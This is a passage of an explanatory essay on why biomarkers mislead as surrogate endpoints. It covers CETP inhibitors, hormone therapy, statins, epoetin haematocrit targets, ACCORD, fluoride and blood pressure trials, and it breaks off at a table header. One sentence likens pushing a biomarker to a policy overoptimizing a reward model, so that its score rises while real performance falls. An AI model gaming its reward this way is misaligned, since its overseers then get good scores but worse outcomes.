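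Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by an average of 5.4 points. Potassium in the blood fell, while sodium, bicarbonate and the hormone aldosterone rose. Aldosterone makes the kidneys retain salt, which is consistent with the other changes. Torcetrapib raises blood pressure even in mice, which have no CETP to block, so this effect must not depend on blocking CETP. In the trial, deaths were more common among patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell the most or whose bicarbonate rose the most.

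The cause of the deaths is still uncertain. Raised blood pressure does not fully explain them, because some were from infections and cancer. In 2012, Philip Barter and colleagues reported that among patients taking the lowest dose of atorvastatin, 10 milligrams, torcetrapib multiplied the risk of death by about 2.7 and the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 1.4. They found no evidence of harm at higher atorvastatin doses, and changes in blood pressure, salts and cholesterol did not account for the pattern. A higher dose of the statin may have protected patients. But the investigators had chosen each patient's dose by how much LDL lowering the patient needed, so patients on different doses may have differed in other ways. Barter and colleagues also looked at the doses separately only after the trial had failed, so the finding could be a coincidence.

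### A faulty molecule or a faulty surrogate?

If torcetrapib failed only because of its effect on aldosterone, a CETP inhibitor without that effect should have worked. Several companies were developing one. European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure* reports that Roche dropped dalcetrapib in 2012 and Eli Lilly dropped evacetrapib in 2015 because neither worked well enough. Merck's anacetrapib reduced coronary events, but the company decided in 2017 not to seek approval.

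| Drug | Patients in outcome trial | HDL | LDL | Ratio for main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31% to +40% | Little change | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18%* | 0.91 |

*All cholesterol outside HDL.

The later drugs had much smaller effects on blood pressure than torcetrapib and did not increase deaths, so the harm was specific to torcetrapib. But HDL was also a poor surrogate. Dalcetrapib raised it by about a third with almost no effect on LDL, and evacetrapib more than doubled it, yet neither drug reduced cardiovascular events.

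Anacetrapib raised HDL by 43 mg/dL. If raising HDL with a drug lowered risk as much as the population studies suggested, that increase alone would have roughly halved the number of coronary events, but events fell by only 9 percent in the trial. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, reports a rule of thumb from Ray, who has led several large cholesterol trials, that events fall by 22 percent for each 38 mg/dL of LDL lowering. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 17 mg/dL, for which the rule predicts a reduction of about 10 percent. The fall in LDL can therefore explain the drug's whole benefit.

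Evacetrapib fits this account less well. Its effect on LDL should have prevented about one event in six, yet it prevented none. Its trial lasted only about two years, compared with four for anacetrapib, and the benefits of lower LDL take time to build. CETP inhibitors also reduce the cholesterol in each LDL particle more than they reduce the number of particles. Evacetrapib cut LDL cholesterol by 31 percent but apolipoprotein B, a protein that indicates the number of particles, by only about 15 percent. If damage to arteries depends on the number of particles, the cholesterol measurement exaggerated the drug's effect.

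Trials of niacin also gave evidence against using HDL as a surrogate endpoint. In the largest, HPS2-THRIVE, about 25,700 patients took niacin or a placebo along with a statin. Niacin raised HDL by 6 mg/dL but did not significantly reduce major vascular events, and it caused serious side effects, including infections and worse control of diabetes.

### Obicetrapib

Obicetrapib is the first CETP inhibitor that any regulator has approved. Its developer, the Dutch company NewAmsterdam Pharma, now presents it as a drug for lowering LDL, although it raises HDL more than torcetrapib did. The company's poster, *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL, not higher HDL.

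The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) lists lower LDL, but not prevention of heart attacks, as the benefit of obicetrapib. The European Commission approved the drug in September 2026, and the UK approved it on 26 November. The MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) reports that LDL fell by 36 and 33 percent relative to placebo in two trials that each lasted a year. Both regulators list high blood pressure among the most common side effects. This deserves attention because torcetrapib raised blood pressure by an average of 5.4 points across a whole trial, but a side effect that up to one patient in ten may report does not show a similar average rise.

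Evidence on whether obicetrapib prevents heart attacks and strokes is still limited. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled 2,884 patients over one year, and NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) reports a 23 percent reduction in cardiovascular events. But only 123 patients had an event, according to ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's lipid lowering effect improves cardiovascular event risk*, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of nearly half to a small increase. The estimate also looks too high. Obicetrapib lowered LDL by about 30 mg/dL more than placebo did, which by Ray's rule should prevent about 16 to 18 percent of events, and fewer in the first year.

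The trial that could settle the question, PREVAIL, has more than 9,500 patients. Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* gave late 2026 as its expected finish, but no results are out as of early December 2026. NewAmsterdam planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial does not stop then, the company's chief executive expects it to end by late 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. The company has also widened the main outcome to include all procedures to reopen or bypass coronary arteries, not just urgent ones. This will produce more events and make the test more sensitive, but non-urgent procedures depend more on a doctor's judgement than deaths or strokes do.

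### Hormone replacement therapy

Oestrogen had done badly in the Coronary Drug Project, which enrolled only men. It lowers LDL and raises HDL in women after the menopause. Observational studies also found that women who took hormones had about half the coronary risk of those who did not. By the 1990s, many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart.

The HERS trial tested oestrogen with a progestin (a synthetic hormone that protects the womb from oestrogen) in 2,763 women who already had coronary disease. The hormones lowered LDL by 11 percent and raised HDL by 10 percent compared with placebo. After about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had died of coronary disease or had a heart attack. The women on hormones had more of these events in the first year, and over the whole trial nearly three times as many of them had blood clots in the veins or lungs.

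The Women's Health Initiative then tested the same combination in 16,608 mostly healthy women. Its investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after about five years. The hazard ratio was 1.29 for coronary disease, 1.41 for stroke and 1.26 for breast cancer. Hip fractures fell by a third, and total deaths did not differ.

Hormones had looked protective for two reasons. Women who chose to take them tended to be healthier and wealthier already, which made the drugs look beneficial in observational studies. The drugs also improved cholesterol, but cholesterol measurements could not show that oral oestrogen tends to promote clotting. Later analyses suggest that age matters too, since women who began treatment within ten years of the menopause had no clear increase in coronary disease, while those who started much later did. Doctors still prescribe hormones for hot flushes and other symptoms, where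 the benefit does not have to be inferred from a surrogate.

### Statins and later LDL-lowering drugs

The FDA approved lovastatin, the first statin, in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. Nobody yet knew whether it would lengthen lives, and the clofibrate results were a reason to doubt it. In 1994, the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study reported results from 4,444 patients with coronary disease who took either simvastatin, another statin, or a placebo. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35 percent. Over about five years, 182 patients on simvastatin and 256 on placebo died, a relative risk of 0.70. Deaths from causes outside the heart and blood vessels were almost equal, with 46 on simvastatin and 49 on placebo.

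If low cholesterol were itself deadly, simvastatin should have caused more non-cardiovascular deaths than clofibrate, because it lowered cholesterol much further. It did not, so clofibrate's own toxicity is a better explanation for the deaths in the WHO trial. By 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration had combined 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each reduction of 1 millimole per litre (about 38 mg/dL) in LDL cut major vascular events by about a fifth and deaths from all causes by 10 percent.

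Statins have other effects, such as reducing inflammation, so these trials alone could not prove that the fall in LDL was responsible. But three drugs that lower LDL in other ways also reduced cardiovascular events in large trials. Ezetimibe reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut. Evolocumab, an antibody, blocks PCSK9, a protein that makes liver cells destroy their LDL receptors. Bempedoic acid slows the production of cholesterol at a different step from statins. In a 2016 comparison of LDL-lowering treatments, non-statin treatments that increase the number of LDL receptors reduced events about as much as statins did for the same fall in LDL.

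Newer trials have also found benefits from drugs that lower LDL. The American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025) reports that evolocumab improved outcomes in patients who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Median LDL after 48 weeks was 45 mg/dL on evolocumab and 109 on placebo. Another drug, inclisiran, stops the liver from making PCSK9. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved it in 2020 and 2021 for its effect on LDL, but the first headline results from a large outcome trial came only in November 2026. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that it reduced cardiovascular events when added to standard treatment.

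### What genes add

Genetic studies can help distinguish a cause of heart disease from something that only accompanies it. Chance largely determines which version of a gene a child inherits from a parent. If one version lowers LDL throughout life, researchers can compare carriers with non-carriers somewhat as they would compare the two groups in a randomized trial. The method, called Mendelian randomization, assumes here that the gene affects heart disease only through LDL.

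For LDL, the genetic evidence is consistent with the trials. In one US study, about 2.6 percent of Black participants carried mutations that disabled one copy of the PCSK9 gene. Compared with other Black participants, they had 28 percent lower LDL and 88 percent less coronary disease. Drugs that lower LDL by a similar amount prevent far less disease, probably because carriers have low LDL from birth and most patients start treatment in middle age or later.

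For HDL the two kinds of evidence also agree, but they point to no benefit from raising it. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers have HDL about 5.5 mg/dL higher than other people and otherwise similar cholesterol levels. Based on the population studies, they should have had 13 percent fewer heart attacks. But when the researchers compared about 21,000 people who had had heart attacks with 95,000 who had not, they found that carriers had the same risk as everyone else.

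Low HDL may predict heart disease partly because people who have it often smoke, carry excess weight, or have diabetes or high levels of other blood fats, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of these influences. The amount of cholesterol in HDL is also a poor measure of how fast HDL removes cholesterol from arteries. For example, some people have a defective receptor that stops the liver from taking cholesterol out of HDL particles. Their HDL is very high, but their risk of coronary disease appears to be higher than normal. A CETP inhibitor may likewise add cholesterol to HDL particles without speeding up its removal from artery walls.

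Genetic studies of CETP help explain the drugs' weak results in trials, where nearly all the patients were taking a statin. Brian Ference and colleagues reported in 2017 that people with gene variants mimicking both a CETP inhibitor and a statin had lower LDL cholesterol, but a smaller fall in the number of LDL particles. Their coronary risk corresponded to the number of particles.

But genetic support does not guarantee that a drug will work. Lipoprotein(a) is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached, and people who inherit high levels of it have more heart attacks. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) describes a seven-year trial of pelacarsen, which lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78 percent in more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease. The drug had no effect on the time to a major cardiovascular event.

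Ray told Campbell that he still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause of heart disease. He suggested that treatment may need to start earlier or last longer, or may work only in patients with even higher levels or other uncontrolled risk factors. These hypotheses are reasonable, but he proposed them after the trial had failed, and each needs its own trial. Someone can inherit a risk that builds up over decades and that a drug cannot reverse at age 65. The result also weakens part of the case for obicetrapib. NewAmsterdam Pharma had attributed 84.5 percent of the apparent benefit in its one-year data to reductions in LDL and lipoprotein(a) together. LDL accounted for most of that, but the share assigned to lipoprotein(a) now looks doubtful.

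### Moving a surrogate from one drug to another

Oestrogen with a progestin lowered LDL but increased strokes, and torcetrapib lowered it but increased deaths, so success with statins does not prove that every drug that lowers LDL will help patients. The trials and genetic studies together justify a narrower prediction, that removing LDL particles from the blood will prevent some heart attacks and strokes, roughly in proportion to the size of the reduction and how long it lasts. A drug's other effects can add to that benefit or cancel it.

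Even drugs of the same class can differ in their effects beyond cholesterol. Cerivastatin, a statin, lowered LDL well, but Bayer withdrew it in 2001 after reports linked it to 52 deaths from a severe breakdown of muscle that is much rarer with other statins. Patients' LDL levels gave no indication of this risk.

The FDA approved enlicitide, a pill that blocks PCSK9, in July 2026, before any trial had shown whether it prevents heart attacks. In two trials with 3,207 adults, it lowered LDL by 56 and 59 percent after 24 weeks. Ray is confident that it will work, because drugs have now reduced cardiovascular events by lowering LDL in five different ways, including with antibodies against PCSK9. His argument is strong for the benefit but much weaker for rare harms, because enlicitide is a new molecule and may have off-target effects that the antibodies lack. If it caused one extra death a year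 for every 1,000 people who took it, trials of that size and length would have included at most one or two such deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

The case for obicetrapib is weaker on both counts. No antibody or other proven drug shares its target, three earlier CETP inhibitors failed to prevent cardiovascular events, and the one that succeeded had a modest effect. Obicetrapib does lower LDL, which is still a good reason to expect some benefit, provided that the number of LDL particles falls too. The European approval allows doctors to prescribe it on that basis but requires the company to submit PREVAIL's final results, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026).

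## Does pushing a biomarker harder make failure more likely?

When a moderate improvement in a biomarker seems to help patients, doctors often try for a larger one. Surrogates may fail because of this further push, even if moderate improvement is safe. AI researchers have seen a similar pattern when training a policy against a reward model, where the policy can first improve and then get worse as its score rises. Medical trials test the idea directly by randomly assigning patients to different targets for the same biomarker. Higher targets for red blood cells did harm, and lower targets for blood sugar had mixed results, but lower targets for blood pressure and LDL cholesterol brought further benefit.

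### Red blood cells in kidney failure

Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys release too little, so most patients on dialysis become anaemic. Doctors measure anaemia by the haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy, or by the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in those cells that carries oxygen. A normal haematocrit of 42 percent corresponds to about 14 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre (g/dL).

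Epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone, reached the US market in 1989 because it reduced the need for blood transfusions. Doctors used it to only partly correct anaemia. Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease* cites a US sample from before 1993, in which almost 70 percent of dialysis patients had haematocrits between 27 and 33 percent. Early studies suggested that patients would do better with normal haematocrits.

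The Normal Hematocrit Study tested this between 1993 and 1996 by randomly assigning dialysis patients with heart disease to a hematocrit target of 42 or 30 percent. Patients with the higher target needed about three times as much epoetin as before. *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values* (Schwab, Bolton and colleagues, 1998) reported on 1,233 patients. The main outcome, death or a first non-fatal heart attack, occurred in 202 patients in the higher-target group and 164 in the lower-target group. The risk ratio was 1.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9.

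That interval is compatible with no harm, but it is oddly wide. With 366 events, an ordinary interval around 1.3 would run from about 1.06 to 1.6. The published one probably allows for the investigators' repeated checks of the data as it came in. Epoetin's current US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives the results of the final analysis, which covered all 1,265 patients. The hazard ratio was 1.28 (1.06 to 1.56) for the main outcome and 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54) for death alone. Thirty-five percent of patients in the higher group died, compared with 29 percent in the lower group.

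Yet within each group, every 10-point rise in haematocrit was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. In his talk at the National Academies, Fleming calculated that the higher target should have reduced deaths by at least 25 percent, since it raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points on average. The median levels on the label imply a gap closer to 7 points and a reduction of about 22 percent. Deaths should have fallen by either calculation, but more patients died in the group with the higher target.

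### Three explanations

More red cells may improve survival only up to a point. They help a severely anaemic patient by carrying more oxygen, but nearer the normal range they thicken the blood, and the added risk of clots may outweigh the benefit. Patients with the 42 percent target reached a median haemoglobin of only 12.6 g/dL, which would be low for a healthy man. If this level itself caused deaths, it must be dangerous for people with kidney failure and heart disease even though it is safe for healthy people.

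The harm may instead come from off-target effects that grow with the dose. Epoetin often raises blood pressure, and about a quarter of dialysis patients who start it need new or stronger blood pressure drugs. It may also promote clotting independently of the number of red cells. In the trial, clots blocked the blood vessel used for dialysis in 39 percent of the higher group and 29 percent of the lower group. But besides more epoetin, the higher group also received more intravenous iron and less effective dialysis.

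Patients who reach a target easily may have been healthier to begin with. In a 1998 comment on the kidney-medicine website HDCN, Peter Bárány pointed out that inflammation, malnutrition and inadequate dialysis make patients resist epoetin and also make them more likely to die. In a hypothetical trial with two dose groups, half the patients in each group are robust and half are frail. On the lower dose, the robust patients reach a haematocrit of 32 percent and 20 percent of them die, while the frail patients reach 28 percent and 40 percent of them die. Tripling the dose lifts the robust patients to 44 percent and the frail ones to 36 percent, but it raises everyone's risk of death by a quarter. Within each dose group, the patients with higher haematocrits die half as often as the others, but the higher dose raises overall mortality from 30 to 37.5 percent.

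The real data fit this pattern. *Should we reconsider iron administration based on prevailing ferritin and hepcidin concentrations?* describes a reanalysis in which a poor response to epoetin predicted death within a year in the higher group. CAST patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress were also more likely to survive.

Differences in patients' health can explain why haematocrit predicted survival within each group, but not why more patients died in the group with the higher target, because randomization had balanced the groups. The excess deaths must have come from the higher haematocrit, from the treatment used to reach it, or from chance.

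### CHOIR, CREATE and TREAT

Three later trials make chance an unlikely explanation for all the harm. They enrolled patients with kidney disease who did not yet need dialysis.

| Trial | Patients | Haemoglobin targets (g/dL) | Risk of main outcome, higher vs lower target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit Study | 1,265 | 14.0 vs 10.0 | 1.28 (1.06 to 1.56) |
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 vs 11.3 | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) |
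| CREATE | 603 | 13.0–15.0 vs 10.5–11.5 | 1.28 (0.88 to 1.89) |
| TREAT | 4,038 | 13.0 vs placebo* | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17) |

*Patients on placebo received the drug if their haemoglobin fell below 9.

CHOIR's main outcome combined death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for heart failure. The trial stopped early because it had little or no chance of showing a benefit from the higher target. *Epoetin Alfa and Risk for Complications*, the trial's published report, notes that the investigators changed both targets after enrolling 347 patients. The lower target had originally been 10.5 to 11.0, so the change brought the targets slightly closer together. The FDA's *Reassessment of the Risks of Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESAs)* (2007), a briefing for its advisers, reports 52 deaths with the higher target and 36 with the lower. It also reports that 64 patients with the higher target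 and 47 with the lower were admitted for heart failure. Heart attacks and strokes were about equally common in both groups, which is surprising if the drug mainly did harm by causing clots.

In CREATE, *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia*, 58 patients in the higher-target group had a cardiovascular event, compared with 47 in the lower-target group. The abstract's hazard ratio of 0.78 must therefore compare the lower target with the higher one, but it is easy to misread as a benefit from the higher target. The table above inverts the ratio to compare higher with lower. CREATE was too small to show harm or rule it out, though more patients with the higher target went on to need dialysis (127 against 111).

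TREAT tested darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin, in patients with type 2 diabetes. It was the largest of the four trials and the only double-blind one. The drug did not change the main cardiovascular outcome, but it nearly doubled strokes, from 1.1 to 2.1 percent of patients a year (hazard ratio 1.92, 1.38 to 2.68). In 2011 Hicham Skali and colleagues found that the patients' haemoglobin, blood pressure, platelet counts and drug doses did not explain the extra strokes.

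Together, the trials give clearer evidence of cardiovascular harm than of increased deaths. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* cites pooled results from six trials in patients not on dialysis, in which higher targets raised the risk of cardiovascular events by 24 percent, with no clear difference in deaths. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) cites another pooled analysis, which included dialysis patients and found more deaths with higher targets.

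### Was it the level or the drug?

A trial that compares targets cannot distinguish the effects of having more red cells from those of having more drug in the body, because patients with the higher target have both. Researchers have tried to separate the two in several ways.

Researchers first looked back at the doses patients had received. These doses are hard to interpret because the frailest patients respond worst and therefore receive the most drug. The FDA's reviewers found that poor responders in the CHOIR trial had a similar risk whichever target they were assigned. That suggests a poor response is partly a sign of illness, but nobody had planned the analysis in advance. Comparisons of ordinary patients conflict. I.M. Matters (2010) reported that among patients with haematocrits of 36 percent or more, mortality was higher at dialysis centres that used more erythropoiesis-stimulating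 agents (ESAs) and iron. *Mortality in dialysis patients may not be associated with ESA dose* followed patients for two years and came to the opposite conclusion about the drugs.

*Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia* (Saglimbene, Palmer and colleagues, 2017) describes an Italian trial that tried to randomize the dose itself. The plan was to give 2,104 dialysis patients a fixed weekly dose of either 4,000 or 18,000 units, but doctors had to adjust the dose if haemoglobin left a safety range of 9.5 to 12.5. After a year the average doses were 8,770 and 10,337 units, and haemoglobin was the same in both groups. The trial stopped at 656 patients with a hazard ratio for death of 0.98 (0.64 to 1.52), which is almost no evidence on whether the dose itself affects survival. Even if the doses had stayed apart, haemoglobin would have differed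 too, making it hard to separate the effects of the two.

A better design holds the haemoglobin level steady and changes how patients reach it. PIVOTAL, a British trial published in 2019, gave 2,141 dialysis patients either high or low doses of intravenous iron, which the body needs to make haemoglobin. Patients on the high dose reached similar haemoglobin levels with about a fifth less epoetin or darbepoetin. They also had fewer deaths and major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 0.85, 0.73 to 1.00). This result is consistent with the drugs doing harm, although the extra iron may itself have helped. It also makes iron a less likely cause of the deaths in the 1998 trial.

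Cancer trials are stronger evidence that the drugs themselves do harm. The label describes one in which 989 patients, who were receiving neither chemotherapy nor radiotherapy, took darbepoetin or a placebo. Median survival was 8 months on the drug and 10.8 months on placebo (hazard ratio 1.30, 1.07 to 1.57). A high haemoglobin level cannot have caused the extra deaths, because the drug group's median was only 10.6, well below the levels that seemed dangerous in kidney disease. However, cancer patients may face a special risk, because in some trials the drugs also seemed to speed tumour growth.

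Polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too many red cells, lets researchers test the effect of a high haematocrit without epoetin. Doctors lower the haematocrit in these patients by drawing blood or with drugs that slow the marrow. One trial compared a target below 45 percent with one of 45 to 50 percent (Medical Xpress, 2012). Cardiovascular deaths and major clots affected 2.7 percent of patients with the lower target and 9.8 percent with the higher one. A high haematocrit can therefore be dangerous in itself, at least in this disease and at levels above those most kidney patients reached.

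Both causes may have contributed in kidney disease. Fleming attributed the excess deaths to off-target effects, probably including clotting, but *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* concludes that the mechanism remains unproven. It is still unsettled in newer data. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used data on 8,628 UK patients to imitate a trial of three hemoglobin targets with limited doses. Compared with a target of 9.5 to 11.5 g/dL, the hazard ratio for death was 0.92 for a target of 10.5 to 12.5 and 1.20 for one of 12.5 to 14.5. These estimates are consistent with a risk that falls and then rises as the target increases, but both confidence intervals include 1.

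The FDA has stopped recommending a haemoglobin target. On the drug label, it warns of greater risks above 11 g/dL, states that no trial has identified a safe target or dose, and advises doctors to use the smallest dose that reduces the need for transfusions. Haemoglobin is still a reasonable surrogate for that reduced need. In the 1998 trial, 30 percent of the higher-target group needed a transfusion, compared with 38 percent of the lower-target group, even though more patients in the higher-target group died.

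### ACCORD and blood sugar

People with type 2 diabetes have more heart attacks and strokes when their haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is higher. The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk to intensive treatment, with a near-normal A1c target of below 6.0 percent, or standard treatment, with a target between 7.0 and 7.9 percent. Within a year, median A1c fell from 8.1 percent to 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group.

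The investigators ended the intensive treatment in February 2008, after an average of three and a half years, because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). Non-fatal heart attacks had fallen by about a quarter, as they had in the WHO trial of clofibrate. Two other large trials from the same period did not find more deaths with intensive treatment.

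| Trial | Patients | A1c reached, intensive vs standard | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% vs 7.5% | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.5% vs 7.3% | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% vs 8.4% | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

ADVANCE is the most informative comparison, because its intensive group reached almost the same A1c as ACCORD's. If an A1c near 6.4 percent were dangerous in itself, deaths should have risen in ADVANCE too, but they did not. ADVANCE patients started with lower blood sugar than ACCORD patients, and their doctors reduced it more slowly and relied less on insulin. In ACCORD, more than 90 percent of the intensive group took rosiglitazone, a drug later suspected of causing heart attacks, compared with 58 percent of the standard group. More than a quarter of ACCORD's intensive group gained over 10 kilograms.

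Later analyses could not attribute the extra deaths in ACCORD's intensive group to dangerously low blood sugar. About 16 percent of that group had an episode in which they needed someone's help, three times the share in the standard group, and patients who had such episodes were more likely to die. ACCORD also showed the pattern seen in the haematocrit trial. In the intensive group, patients with lower A1c during treatment died less often, and the excess deaths were among those whose A1c stayed above 7 percent despite the treatment. Treating patients aggressively when they did not respond may have caused the harm. Those patients may instead have been sicker, but that would not explain why they did worse than similar patients in the standard group.

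Chance may explain part of ACCORD's result. When researchers pooled these trials with an earlier British one in 2009, intensive control reduced major cardiovascular events by 9 percent and left deaths about the same (hazard ratio 1.04, 0.90 to 1.20). After about nine years of follow-up, total deaths in ACCORD's two groups were nearly equal, though cardiovascular deaths were still higher in the intensive group. In ADVANCE, intensive control slowed kidney damage, which is consistent with A1c's use as a surrogate for harm to small blood vessels.

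Empagliflozin, a later diabetes drug, makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. In a 2015 trial of 7,020 patients with diabetes and cardiovascular disease, it reduced deaths by 32 percent, although A1c ended only about 0.3 points lower than on placebo. The drug probably protects the heart and kidneys mostly in ways other than lowering blood sugar. A doctor who ranked diabetes treatments by how far they lowered A1c would have put ACCORD's regimen well ahead of empagliflozin.

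### Fluoride and bone density

Sodium fluoride produced one of the largest improvements in any surrogate, but the improvement was misleading for a different reason. Older women with osteoporosis have thin bones that break easily, and low bone density on a scan predicts fractures. Fluoride stimulates the cells that build bone. In 1990, Lawrence Riggs and colleagues reported a four-year trial in which 202 women took calcium with either 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo.

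Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35 percent in the women taking fluoride, but they had about as many new spinal fractures as the women on placebo. They also had three times as many fractures elsewhere, 72 against 24. Fluoride becomes part of the bone mineral and changes its structure, so the new bone was dense but weak. Fluoride also slightly reduced density in the forearm, where the bone is mostly hard and compact.

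Lowering the dose of fluoride brought no clear benefit. A French trial of 354 women, published in 1998, used smaller amounts and raised spinal bone density by 10.8 percent, compared with 2.4 percent on calcium and vitamin D alone. It found no reduction in spinal fractures. However, a 2000 review of the fluoride trials found that the risk of fractures outside the spine increased with the dose.

Alendronate, which slows the breakdown of existing bone, raised spinal bone density by only about 6 percent more than placebo in a large trial, but it roughly halved new spinal fractures and hip fractures. A bone density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, which is a good guide to strength only if the mineral is normal. With fluoride, bone of the same density no longer had the same strength, so there was no safe density doctors could have aimed for.

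### Blood pressure and LDL

Doctors had reason to fear that lowering blood pressure too far would also do harm, because in many observational studies patients with the lowest readings died more often than those with moderate ones. The SPRINT trial compared a systolic target below 120 with one below 140 in 9,361 people over 50 who had high blood pressure and other cardiovascular risks, but no diabetes or previous stroke. After a year, the groups' systolic pressures averaged 121 and 136.

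SPRINT stopped early, in 2015, because the lower blood pressure target was saving lives. Major cardiovascular events fell by a quarter (hazard ratio 0.75, 0.64 to 0.89), and 155 patients with the lower target died, compared with 210 with the standard target (0.73, 0.60 to 0.90). Patients with the lower target took an average of 2.8 blood pressure drugs instead of 1.8. The additional medication caused more off-target effects, including fainting, abnormal salt levels and sudden kidney injury, but the benefit outweighed them. Doctors may have avoided worse side effects by adding different kinds of drugs, whereas kidney doctors could only give more of the same one.

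In an observational study of 22,672 patients with coronary disease, published within a year of SPRINT, those with treated blood pressure below 120 had a 56 percent higher risk of cardiovascular events than those between 120 and 129. Some of the patients below 120 probably had low blood pressure because their hearts were failing. Their illness would have made low blood pressure look more dangerous than it was, whereas illness in the haematocrit trial had made the improved biomarker look too beneficial. The patients in the two blood pressure studies also differed, so SPRINT does not prove that a low target is safe in everyone with coronary disease.

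Evidence in people with diabetes came later. ACCORD separately compared the same two blood pressure targets in 4,733 patients, and the lower target reduced strokes but not cardiovascular events as a whole (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% CI 0.73 to 1.06). That comparison was probably too small to detect the benefit, because BPROAD, a Chinese trial published in 2024, repeated it in 12,821 people with diabetes and found a 21 percent reduction in major cardiovascular events. These results don't mean that lower is always better. SPRINT measured blood pressure with an automatic device after a period of rest, usually with no staff in the room, which gives lower readings than a hurried check in a clinic. A doctor who aimed for 120 on an ordinary reading would therefore treat patients more aggressively than SPRINT did.

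With LDL, the treatments that lowered the biomarker less had worse results. Fleming cited a review of 50 trials of early treatments, including diets, hormones and clofibrate-like drugs. These treatments lowered LDL by about 10 percent, a third as much as statins, and did not improve overall survival. If a treatment carries a fixed risk, as some of these did, the benefit from a small improvement in the biomarker may not outweigh it.

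Treat Stroke to Target, published in 2020, assigned 2,860 people who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke to an LDL target of either below 70 mg/dL or 90 to 110 mg/dL. The lower target reduced major cardiovascular events by 22 percent (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.98), although the trial ran out of money before reaching its planned number of events. In another trial, adding evolocumab to statins lowered median LDL to 30 mg/dL and prevented more events than statins alone. If the benefit of lower LDL reverses at some point, it does so below the levels these trials tested.

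Two other trials lowered LDL by nearly the same additional amount and found similar benefits, but the harm depended on which drug doctors used to lower it. SEARCH compared 80 milligrams of simvastatin with 20 in 12,064 heart attack survivors. The higher dose lowered LDL by a further 14 mg/dL and reduced major vascular events by 6 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. It also caused 53 cases of serious muscle damage, compared with 2 on the lower dose, and in 2011 the FDA told doctors not to start new patients at that dose. IMPROVE-IT instead added ezetimibe to simvastatin in 18,144 patients with recent coronary disease. LDL fell by a further 16 mg/dL and cardiovascular events again fell by 6 percent, but muscle damage was equally rare in both groups.

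## How can a good predictor be wrong about a treatment?

Premature beats, HDL and haematocrit all helped doctors forecast which patients would do badly. The correlations were real, but using them to judge treatments was a mistake. Forecasts are based on comparing patients who already differ, such as those with many premature beats and those with few. Judging a drug requires comparing what happens to the same patients with and without it, so researchers can forecast outcomes exactly and still be wrong about what a drug will do.

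### An invented example

Suppose the following rule gives a heart attack survivor's risk of death over ten months, in percent. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the death rates in CAST.

risk = 0.3 × B + 7.1 × T

Suppose a patient's risk, in percent, is 0.3 × B + 7.1 × T, where B is the number of premature beats an hour and T is 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 if not. Researchers who have records only of untreated patients will find that risk equals 0.3 × B, which predicts those patients' risk perfectly. If the drug then cuts a patient's beats from 10 an hour to 2, the forecast falls from 3.0 to 0.6 percent, but the actual risk rises to 7.7 percent because the drug itself adds 7.1 percentage points.

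| Beats an hour, without and with the drug | Risk without the drug | Forecast with the drug | Actual risk with the drug |
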